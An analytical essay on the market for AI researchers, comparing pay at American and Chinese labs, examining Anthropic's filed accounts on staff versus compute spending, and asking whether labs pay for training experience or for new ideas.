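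Epoch AI has compared early-career pay at American labs and DeepSeek. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic tend to earn around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000–100,000 yuan a month and receive the equivalent of 14 monthly payments a year, for a total of $100,000–200,000. After adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, Epoch AI still finds that the American labs pay about twice as much.

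The $350,000 figure is a round estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with an average of $1.5 million in stock at OpenAI unless it excludes most stock or junior staff receive much less than the average. The comparison with DeepSeek matters more than the exact sum. If American labs wanted only a few exceptional people, they would not need to pay juniors twice what DeepSeek does. But the American labs may simply be richer, and San Francisco's cost of living is hard to capture in a national adjustment.

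Job advertisements provide weaker evidence about which skills labs want. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that frontier companies' postings for "go-to-market" roles, such as selling products to businesses, were increasing fast. Growth in such jobs reflects a lab's commercial plans more than any shortage of researchers. Advertisements for research jobs ask for a mixture of science and engineering. OpenAI's posting for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* combines three job titles, for a team that builds AI systems to speed up research and eventually carry it out. The work includes designing evaluations, automating research workflows and training models to develop abilities they lack.

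A job advertisement shows that a lab wants to hire someone, but not how hard the job is to fill. Labs also have little reason to advertise for the few people they want most, since they already know who those people are. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, approached many of Meta's candidates in person.

### The offers of 2025

In July 2025, Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta offered up to hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at rivals including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*, published by Axios that August, cites New York Times reporting that offers to elite researchers were more typically in the tens of millions.

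The largest reported offer was from Meta to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta a few months later. A Meta spokesperson called the newspaper's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", and Zuckerberg had already said that many of the published figures were wrong.

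$1.5 billion over six years is $250 million a year. That is a maximum, because the total was "as much as" $1.5 billion and the period was "at least" six years. It is over a hundred times the pay threshold for the top 1% of industry researchers in 2021.

A total pay figure usually combines several kinds of pay, some of which the employee may never receive. Salary is certain as long as the job lasts. A signing bonus comes at the start, but the employee may have to repay it after leaving early. Stock vests in stages, so the employee fully owns each part only after staying until a set date, and the total may assume that the share price will rise. Performance bonuses depend on meeting targets.

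Suppose the press reports an offer of "up to $100 million over four years". It consists of a salary of $1 million a year, a signing bonus of $6 million, and shares worth $60 million at today's price, a quarter of which vest each year. To reach $100 million, someone has assumed that the share price will rise by half. (These figures are invented.)

| | Shares rise by half | Shares stay flat | Shares stay flat, researcher leaves after one year |
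|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $4 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Signing bonus | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Shares | $90 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| Total | $100 million | $70 million | $22 million |

At today's share price, the offer is worth $17.5 million a year, less than a fifth of the number in the headline. This annual figure is the one to compare with another researcher's salary or the price of chips.

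Options would widen the gap. Axios describes most of the money in Meta's offers as stock options, which pay only if the share price rises above its level on the day of hiring. If the $60 million of shares in the example were options instead, they would bring in $30 million if the share price rose 50% and nothing if it stayed flat. Options were riskier for new recruits in the summer of 2025 because Meta's shares were at a record high, after gaining about 28% that year.

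Tulloch's offer also differs from ordinary pay because he was a founder. Leaving meant giving up some or all of his stake in the company, so a tempting offer had to cover the value of that stake as well as several years of work.

The 2025 reports are the least reliable American evidence on pay because the people and companies involved had an interest in how the offers were described. Candidates could use a rumour of a high offer to bargain with the next bidder. Meta had reason to play down its offers because thousands of its existing engineers might ask for the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to stop staff from leaving when he told them that Meta had failed to get its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". Separate accounts agree well enough that offers in the tens of millions almost certainly existed. The figures in the hundreds of millions show at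 most what one company was prepared to pay under favourable assumptions.

### China's split market

Chinese reports from 2026 describe more levels of the market than American ones, although they rely heavily on recruiters. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a feature on the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), arranges the pay of people who build large models as a pyramid. The dollar figures use a rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

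| Group | Reported yearly package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | A few at each company |
| Stars known across the industry | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10–20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($700,000) | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2–3 million yuan ($280,000–420,000) | The largest group |

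Doctoral interns in the most important areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could earn 5,000–6,000 yuan a day. Like the American offers, these companies' pay packages are not all cash. A graduate who joined ByteDance for 6 million yuan said the total included options, bonuses and a special class of stock tied to Doubao, the company's AI assistant.

Averages are much lower. 虎嗅网's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, cites data from the careers platform Maimai for January to April 2026. AI scientists and team leaders averaged 132,796 yuan a month and algorithm researchers 74,441, or about $220,000 and $125,000 over twelve months. The second figure is less than half of what Wallstreetcn gives for an ordinary algorithm researcher, likely in part because its feature covers only the highest-paying companies. Recruiters also often earn a percentage of the salaries they negotiate,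 which gives them an interest in making high pay sound normal. Huxiu's article needs some care too, because it puts Alibaba's spending on recruiting students abroad as interns at $50 billion, which cannot be right.

By late 2026 pay for experienced people had risen further. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relays reporting by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, traces the increase to a large company that offered triple pay to engineers at leading start-ups in late 2025. Core specialists at DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, now routinely receive 10 million yuan a year after three to five years' experience. Recruiters said that a senior DeepSeek researcher would not consider less than 20 million yuan ($2.8 million). Ten million yuan is 7 to 14 times a starting salary at DeepSeek, based on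 Epoch AI's figures, though the multiple is rough because the sources and dates differ. A few years at the right company seem to raise pay far more than a doctorate does.

At the top end, the researcher Guo Daya joined ByteDance in April for a package that reporters put at around 100 million yuan. According to Huxiu, such researchers usually care more about chips, data, research direction and their immediate boss's ability than about pay. Guo chose ByteDance mainly because it was prioritising AI agents, his speciality.

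Meanwhile, the market for beginners has weakened. 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), a November report on the news site Phoenix, summarises an interview with Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan and now has an AI start-up. He said that in 2023 and 2024, when dozens of Chinese companies were building their own models, a new PhD graduate without experience could earn 3–4 million yuan. In 2026, he said, some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top model companies could not get a job interview.

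In December, a second report on the same site, 凤凰网's *中国大模型内幕* (2026), described a doctoral student in Shanghai who had more than ten papers but was still waiting for an offer. Some classmates had received packages of 3–5 million yuan, but they thought the job market was much worse than the year before. One industry insider had heard that a well-known model start-up was paying interns 250 yuan a day, compared with 8,000 at ByteDance in 2025. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the second is hearsay, but they are consistent with ChinaTechNews's report that companies now want almost only people who joined a leading lab straight from a top university and have delivered complete projects there.

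Wei claimed that the top hundred researchers in foundation models (the large general models that other products depend on) are now in oversupply. He divides the workforce into three groups: geniuses, who can open a new direction and are always scarce; talented people; and "hands". He said many excellent researchers now only implement details. But he called 100 million yuan a year "not expensive" for the best, because training can cost tens of billions. Ng made the same argument about pay at Meta, citing the company's hardware budget.

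The small number of senior jobs may explain how packages of 20 million yuan can coexist with an oversupply of the best hundred people. An intern at the model company MiniMax told Phoenix that China has five or six serious foundation-model teams, each with four or five stages of development and no more than two or three people in charge of each stage. Phoenix concluded that fewer than 200 people hold the core positions. Multiplying the intern's numbers gives only 40 to 90, of whom 10 to 18 would be in charge of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A recruiter quoted by Wallstreetcn thought that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. If both guesses are even roughly right, many more people could lead pre-training than the teams need.

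The number of such jobs depends on how many companies can afford to train a large model. ChinaTechNews puts the number of companies at about a dozen, and Wei expects no more than seven or eight to remain in 2027. A shortage of compute can look like a shortage of talent, because when a company stops training its own models, it lets experienced people go and beginners lose a place to learn.

A company might pay 20 million yuan for a DeepSeek researcher even if qualified people are plentiful, because it wants DeepSeek's trade secrets or hopes to weaken a competitor. An employee of one large company told Wallstreetcn that the company had identified a rival's ten most important people and was trying to hire all of them. If they would not come, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to find investors. Since the company was happy for them to go elsewhere, it was not trying to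 hire them only for the research they would do.

ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. In normal times, the second team must add much less than the first. Strong researchers can therefore be hard for outsiders to hire even when an extra one would add little to the lab that employs them.

The weak market for beginners may have other causes. AI systems now do some of the work that companies used to give junior staff. A master's student with a job told Phoenix that after a day of eleven or twelve hours she felt like a driver who only pressed the enter key. Employers have also moved hiring towards applications. Huxiu found in June that companies were competing hardest for people who could build AI agents into ordinary business, including experienced workers over 35, a group that Chinese technology firms used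 to lay off first. Graduates rejected by foundation-model teams may still be in demand elsewhere.

China is also short of advanced chips because of American export controls, so its labs may run out of useful work for junior researchers sooner than American labs. The higher starting pay at OpenAI and Anthropic fits this explanation. But in August 2025, Axios described a similar divide in the United States, where companies competed for the few people who had built the most advanced models while recent graduates feared that entry-level jobs were disappearing.

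The Chinese reports suggest that AI companies are short of people who have already trained a leading model or who can see what to try next, rather than researchers in general. If the shortage were general, companies would have every reason to hire able graduates and train them. More large training runs would produce more experienced people within a few years, but nobody knows how to produce more of the researchers Wei calls geniuses.

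## What the labs' accounts say about spending on staff and on compute

A lab's accounts cover all its staff and all the compute it pays for, so they don't depend on rumours about individual offers. The most detailed published accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

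### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff cost $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives staff costs for the third quarter, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives compute costs. The staff and compute figures for early 2025 in this table are calculated from the growth rates Anthropic reported.

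| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Staff | $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Staff cost as a share of revenue | 46% | 19% | 10% |
| Staff cost as a share of staff and compute together | 19% | 26% | 15% |

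Staff costs were about 15% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, down from 46%, mainly because sales grew. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while staff costs rose nearly sixfold. The lower percentage is therefore not evidence that people matter less to research.

The comparison with compute is more useful, but much of the compute serves customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development accounted for most of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and serving customers for less than a third. If research and development accounted for two thirds, it used about $6 billion of compute, nearly twice the cost of the entire staff.

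Anthropic has also made purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About half falls due before 2031 and the rest by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150–175 billion in expected compute payments. There is no comparable figure for staff, because companies do not sign contracts of that length with researchers. Comparing the $895 billion with one year's salaries would therefore exaggerate the gap between spending on compute and spending on staff.

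The net loss can also be misleading. Anthropic lost $104 billion in nine months, but Sacra attributes $94 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so the liability grows on paper as the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $1.26 billion.

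### Why the average employee costs $1.3 million

Kabir divides third-quarter staff costs by the number of employees and gets $106,920 a month, or about $1.3 million a year. This average includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. It could result from fairly even pay, or from a few hundred researchers earning several million dollars each and everyone else earning much less. It slightly understates the cost per employee, because Kabir appears to have used the end-of-quarter headcount and the company was probably still hiring during the quarter.

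Stock-based compensation made up $1.07 billion of the $1.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). That is about $810,000 a year per employee, which leaves around $475,000 each for salaries and other costs.

A rising share price can increase the stock part of staff costs even if talent is no scarcer. American companies generally value a grant of shares at the price on the day of the grant, then spread that cost over the years in which the shares vest. Suppose a lab grants each new engineer shares that vest at 1,000 a year. If the price is $100 on the day of the grant, the lab records a cost of $100,000 a year. If the price has reached $400 when it hires the next engineer, the same number of shares costs $400,000 a year, although the job and the supply of engineers are unchanged. The lab could prevent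 this by setting each grant at a fixed dollar value, so that new engineers get fewer shares when the price is higher.

Anthropic attributed the increase in its stock compensation in the first half of 2026 to a larger workforce. A higher share price could also have contributed, since it makes a grant of a given number of shares cost more. Judging by the valuations that Sacra lists, Anthropic's share price rose by up to about four and a half times between its funding rounds of September 2025 and May 2026.

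By contrast, the accounts understate the current value of shares granted before the price rose. The recorded cost stays at the old price, while the employee's unvested shares become much more valuable. A competitor hiring the employee may have to replace those shares at the new price. Its offer could run to tens of millions of dollars, partly because the employee's current company has done well.

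Anthropic had granted another $32.3 billion of stock compensation, about $6 million per employee, that it had not yet recorded as a cost. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take seven and a half years to record it all, but such shares commonly vest over four years. Recorded staff costs are therefore likely to rise sharply even if Anthropic hires nobody. Some of the $32.3 billion will never become a cost, because employees who leave early lose their unvested shares. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year into a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

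What counts as a staff cost is also uncertain. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded almost $2 billion for a donation-matching programme separately from staff costs. This was more than all its stock compensation. If the programme matches shares that employees give to charity, as Anthropic's earlier ones did, it is partly a benefit that helps the company recruit.

### OpenAI and the Chinese labs

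OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute.

Half of $34 billion is $17 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, triple the 2025 amount, which also implies about $17 billion for 2025. The match is encouraging but could be partly luck, since OpenAI may pay Microsoft for things other than compute and also buys compute elsewhere.

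Compute made up around half of OpenAI's costs in 2025. At Anthropic, it made up slightly more than half of the $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending has been catching up with OpenAI's in absolute terms. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

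OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, almost twice what Anthropic recorded. But Anthropic's $32.3 billion of unrecorded stock is large enough to close that gap, so the difference may reflect when the companies record stock more than how much they give.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), published prospectuses when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used the prospectuses to divide each company's costs into research compute, other compute, staff (including stock compensation) and everything else. Both companies spent more on compute than on staff. They are far smaller than Anthropic and pay their researchers less, so this pattern is not limited to the richest American labs. Low salaries could still explain part of it, because they reduce staff's share of the budget for the same number of researchers.

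The prospectuses also allowed Denain and Wu to estimate how much research compute goes on final training runs. The method is to estimate what the final runs cost and divide by the company's total spending on research compute. An outsider can estimate the cost of a run from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from, using the rule of thumb

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text, each about as long as a short word. For a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 2.5 million hours, which at $2 an hour costs $5 million. (This model is invented.) The estimate leaves out failed attempts, and it does not suit reinforcement learning,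 in which the model generates much of its own training material.

Denain and Wu's estimates imply that for every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. Even if the final runs' share were twice as large as estimated, it would still be less than half of each company's spending on research compute.

### From shares of cost to influence on progress

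Some economists and forecasters use spending to infer how much each input contributes to progress. The inference usually starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how inputs combine:

progress = A × L^α × C^β

Here L is the amount of research labour, C is the amount of research compute, and A is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly labour and compute affect the rate of progress. If α is 0.3, 1% more labour raises that rate by about 0.3%.

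Suppose the lab can buy as much of either input as it likes at a fixed price. If it spends S dollars on staff, an extra dollar buys 1/S more labour and so raises progress by a fraction α/S. An extra dollar on compute, where it spends K dollars, raises progress by β/K. As in the earlier example of a $10 billion budget, the lab should move money between the two until these gains are equal:

α/S = β/K, and therefore α/β = S/K

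The ratio of spending on staff and compute equals the ratio of their influence on progress. If we also assume that doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, the exponents α and β add up to 1, and each equals its input's share of the total cost. Without that assumption, we can infer only the ratio of the exponents from spending. Their sum would be less than 1 if researchers duplicated one another's work.

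In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and about $6 billion on research compute. Staff accounted for 34% of the total, so α would be 0.34 and β 0.66. With these values, 1% more compute would speed up progress about twice as much as 1% more labour, so by this measure compute would be the bottleneck.

The calculation assumes that the lab has already balanced its spending, so it cannot show whether an extra dollar would produce more progress if spent on talent or on compute. Anyone who believes that labs spend too little on either has to reject this assumption, which the calculation needs.

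Tadepalli uses quite different weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, taken from Ryan Greenblatt's model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's AI models. With those weights, Anthropic would do best to spend about $5 billion of its $9.15 billion on labour and $4.1 billion on compute. That would mean it spends much too little on people, but before drawing that conclusion, we should check whether the accounts measure the two inputs properly.

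### How much the answer depends on the accounting

The next table starts with Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Labour | Research compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | $6.0 billion | 34% |
| Count only half of staff cost as research | $1.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 21% |
| Leave out final training runs | $3.2 billion | $4.6–5.4 billion | 37–40% |
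| Count compute for AI-led research as labour | $3.9 billion | $5.3 billion | 42% |
| Spread the unrecorded stock over three years | $6.5 billion | $6.0 billion | 52% |
| Value all research compute at 50% above its recorded cost | $3.2 billion | $9.0 billion | 26% |

The first correction is to remove Anthropic's salespeople, lawyers and other staff who do not do research. The figure of one-half is a guess. Researchers are probably paid more than other staff, so their share of the cost should be higher than their share of the headcount. Removing final training runs matters less, but makes sense when studying how labour and experiments combine to produce new ideas. The range comes from applying the shares for OpenAI and MiniMax to Anthropic.

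Anthropic estimated that AI-led research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Tadepalli's model, that compute should count as labour if it mainly ran agents that wrote code and planned experiments, because those agents were doing researchers' work, and as compute if it mainly ran the experiments the agents had designed. One week is a small sample, and the share is likely to grow as agents improve.

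Stock makes the largest difference. If the $32.3 billion of stock were recorded as a cost evenly over three years, it would add about $5.4 billion every six months, compared with the roughly $2 billion of stock compensation recorded in the first half of 2026. Labour's share would rise to 52%, close to Greenblatt's 55%. But some of that stock went to people who joined after June, and some of its value reflects the higher share price. The result supports Greenblatt's weights only if a rise in the value of the whole company shows that its researchers have more influence on progress.

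### Chips that money cannot buy in time

For the price in the last row of the table, the calculation requires the cost of one more chip, not the average cost of those the lab already has. These can differ greatly when supply is short.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion, just over half its compute bill, on short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts. A cost-conscious company would pay such a premium only if it needed chips sooner than its cheaper contracts could deliver them. One supplier may be SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that it charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters, under an agreement that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

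Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

Manufacturing capacity partly limits the supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only 12% of the output of advanced processors. Higher prices can move chips from one buyer to another, but manufacturers cannot make many more chips until they expand memory production and packaging. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly reported that the large cloud companies were not buying enough compute to meet demand, although they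 were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Some of that money was for future data centres and power.

A lab that can't get all the chips it wants spends less on compute than it would choose to, so compute's share of cost understates its influence. The table assumes that an extra chip costs 50% more than the recorded average. That figure is invented, and an extra chip's true value to the lab could be much higher.

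Anthropic's sales give some idea of what a lab gives up by using compute for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in over $5 on average. If more customers had been waiting at the same prices, moving $1 of compute from research to sales would have brought in about $5, so Anthropic would have been treating the compute it kept for research as worth at least that much. The calculation fails if few customers were waiting, and the next customer may well have paid less than the average one. Still, the accounting cost of research compute could be far below what a lab gives up by using it.

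Long contracts can make compute's share of spending overstate or understate how scarce compute is. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with compute spending of about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. It must pay this money whatever it later learns about the value of researchers. If customer demand is lower than expected, the spare chips will go to research at almost no extra cost, and the accounts will show a large share of spending on compute even though the lab has more than it needs.

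Labs may also be unable to hire people with experience of large-scale training at any sensible price, in which case their spending on staff will be too low relative to staff's influence. The accounts contain no measure of this shortage to compare with the premium for short-term chips. We therefore know that scarce chips push compute's influence above its share of costs, but not whether a shortage of talent offsets some or all of that effect.

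### A formula that assumes the answer

Even with perfect accounts, the formula would have a problem, because a Cobb-Douglas function assumes that each input's influence stays the same after large changes. For small changes, the link between spending and influence doesn't depend on that assumption. It holds for any smooth relationship between inputs and progress, as long as the lab can buy what it wants at fixed prices.

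If every researcher at a lab needs exactly $2 million of compute a year and costs $1 million to employ, staff take a third of the budget. Hiring ten times as many researchers without adding chips would not speed up progress at all, because the extra researchers would have nothing to run their experiments on. But someone applying a Cobb-Douglas function to the lab's accounts would set α at one third and predict that progress would be 2.15 times as fast (10^⅓). At another lab with identical accounts, the extra researchers might make up for most of the missing compute by choosing experiments better. The two labs differ in the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which the accounts alone do not reveal and which a Cobb-Douglas function assumes is 1 whatever the data. Tadepalli argues that the conclusion about Anthropic's acceleration does not depend on this particular equation,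 but a forecast in which AI multiplies research labour tenfold does depend on it.

Under Cobb-Douglas, each input's share of cost should also stay constant when prices change, as long as its influence is stable. At Anthropic, staff went from 19% of combined spending on staff and compute in early 2025 to 26% a year later and 15% in the third quarter of 2026. If the model held exactly, the influence of talent would have risen by more than a third and then fallen by over 40% within months. Expensive short-term compute and the timing of stock costs are much more likely explanations. This is an imperfect test because the figures include staff outside research and compute used to serve customers, but shares this unstable are a poor basis for choosing a fixed exponent to represent talent's influence.

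## Experience in training large models and the ability to find new ideas

A lab's accounts show what it pays its researchers, but not whether it is paying for experience in training large models or for the ability to find new ideas. More people would have that experience if more companies had enough chips, so if labs pay mainly for experience, part of the talent shortage comes from an earlier shortage of compute. Nobody knows how to teach people to find new ideas, so if labs pay mainly for that ability, buying more chips will not end the shortage.

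### What a star researcher brings

The most practical thing a recruit can bring is know-how from large training runs. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how much computer code to mix into the training text and which failures to expect. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the model's prediction errors spiked about 20 times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved shortly before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Google published this remedy, so it is no longer scarce. But someone who has worked on several large runs has probably seen failures that nobody has described in public, and may recognise in an hour a problem that would take a newcomer a week to identify.

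A recruit may also know a competitor's unpublished results, such as a promising design that the competitor dropped because its advantage disappeared in larger models. People can share such knowledge in a sentence, so some of it leaks before anyone changes jobs. Wallstreetcn found that job interviews had become the most common way for technical details to leak between Chinese companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI in the United States for allegedly using internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

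Research taste is harder to pass on. Two researchers can look at the same result from a small model, and only one correctly guesses that it will hold for a large one.

A few researchers find ideas that change what the rest of the field works on. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. In 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering.

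| What the lab gets | How a person acquires it | How long it probably stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how from large runs | Working on large runs | A few years, until methods and scale have changed |
| A rival's unpublished results | Working for the rival | Months, and the lab needs to learn them only once |
| Research taste | Many experiments, and perhaps aptitude | Many years, if the field does not change too much |
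| New ideas | Unclear | Each idea spreads within months, but the ability to have more may last a career |

### Buying recipes

Chinese researchers call the combination of know-how and inside knowledge a "recipe" (配方). It covers the size of the model, the proportions of the data, the order of training and the tricks that make it work. Wallstreetcn compares it to the early semiconductor industry, in which companies could never write all the details of a manufacturing process into a patent. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes over 100 million ($14 million), so hiring someone who already knows the result can be cheaper than repeating the experiment.

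Two hires show AI companies gaining training experience from competitors. In the second half of 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had been responsible for pre-training on text, images and video at Alibaba. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou with quick progress that laid the groundwork for Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. In 2026, Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot AI. Cheng's main contribution there was to post-training for coding agents, which was Zhipu's strength.

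ByteDance was hiring many other people at the same time as Zhou, so we cannot tell how much of Seedance's success depended on one recruit. A change of leadership at Seed, ByteDance's model team, is better evidence that labs value direct experience over general ability. The team's first head, Zhu Wenjia, was a senior engineer who had worked mainly on search, recommendations and advertising and had never trained a large model. In 2025 ByteDance gave the job to Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu to join.

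### Yolo runs

Scientists usually learn to change one thing at a time, so they know what caused the result. With large models this is slow and expensive. AI researchers therefore sometimes attempt a "yolo run", named after the phrase "you only live once". They make many changes at once, choose the settings by judgement, and train the whole model without first testing each part.

Suppose a team wants to make ten changes, and a full experiment costs 50 million yuan ($7 million). Testing the changes separately would cost $70 million and would not reveal how they interact, since ten changes allow 1,024 combinations. A yolo run, which tries all ten at once, costs $7 million. If one wrong choice ruins the run, a researcher who is right about each change 90% of the time will succeed in 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰), and one who is right 97% of the time will succeed in 74%. If they make ten fresh choices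 after every failure, the first researcher will spend about $20 million on average before a run works, and the second will spend about $9.5 million, roughly half as much.

The example is exaggerated, because a wrong choice usually makes a model somewhat worse rather than ruining it, and a team can test some changes on small models with little compute. But some problems appear only at full size, and for those the team has to rely on judgement instead of tests.

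Experience surely contributes to the 97%, because a person who has watched many runs has seen more choices go wrong. It may not explain all of it, since colleagues who watched the same runs can still disagree about the next one. Yolo runs therefore depend on both experience and taste, and they appeal most to a lab that is short of compute or time. Meta, which has a great many chips, says it plans a more cautious "scaling ladder", in which it uses each generation of models to confirm that its methods work before it trains a larger one (Fortune, 2026).

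### Experience as a product of compute

A researcher cannot learn to manage a training run on ten thousand chips at a company that has five hundred. Wallstreetcn reports that only a few leading Chinese companies and laboratories have the compute and data to provide this experience, and that very few of their employees get to direct a run. The recruiter's guess that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training reflects this scarcity. A human resources manager at ByteDance gave Wallstreetcn a similar figure, saying that the company's list had a few hundred names when it began to pursue core researchers in 2024.

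Liu Yu's career shows how valuable access to chips can be. As a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, Liu had trained models on more than 4,000 chips by 2024, when few people had used even a thousand. After Liu left to start a company, so many investors approached that Liu refused to meet most of them.

Part of such a person's market value comes from compute that a previous employer paid for. If a researcher watched 20 experiments fail at $7 million each, the old employer spent $140 million on those lessons. A new employer that was about to make the same mistakes would save up to $140 million, plus time, by hiring the researcher, and would owe the old employer nothing.

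Some young researchers who spoke to Wallstreetcn would give up cash for a place on the core training team of a leading model, because it would improve every later offer. This draws them to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, where they can get such a place sooner. In effect, they are giving up part of their salary for access to compute, which they would probably not do if employers cared only about talent.

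However, the number of experienced people may not grow in proportion to the number of chips. A lab that gets ten times as much compute may do one training run that is ten times as large instead of ten runs, and one run needs only one team to direct it. Growth in scale also makes older experience less useful, because someone who trained models on a thousand chips in 2023 has not met the problems that appear with a hundred thousand. People with up-to-date experience could therefore remain scarce as long as labs keep making their runs larger, even if chips are plentiful.

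Experience with large runs is also not enough. Meta had trained large models for years before 2025, so it already employed many people who had worked on them. It still looked for outsiders, presumably because its own staff had learned on less successful models. The useful experience may come from working where the best methods are already in use, or the outsiders may have better research taste.

### How long a new idea stays valuable

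People who think labs pay for inventiveness can point out that experience with the old methods would never have produced the Transformer, and can name researchers who have succeeded repeatedly. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, led early work on "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, and later devised a form of the Transformer that is cheaper to run. According to Huxiu, Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, in a deal that brought its two founders back to Google. David Silver had a leading part in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and other games.

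Luck would produce some repeated successes too. If 10,000 equally able researchers each tried five ambitious projects, with a 2% chance of a major success each time, about 38 would succeed at least twice, but on average fewer than one would succeed three times. Three successes are therefore hard to explain by luck alone. Circumstances could still have contributed a lot, because Shazeer and Silver worked with excellent colleagues at a company with an unusually large amount of compute, and an early success makes it easier to get resources for the next project.

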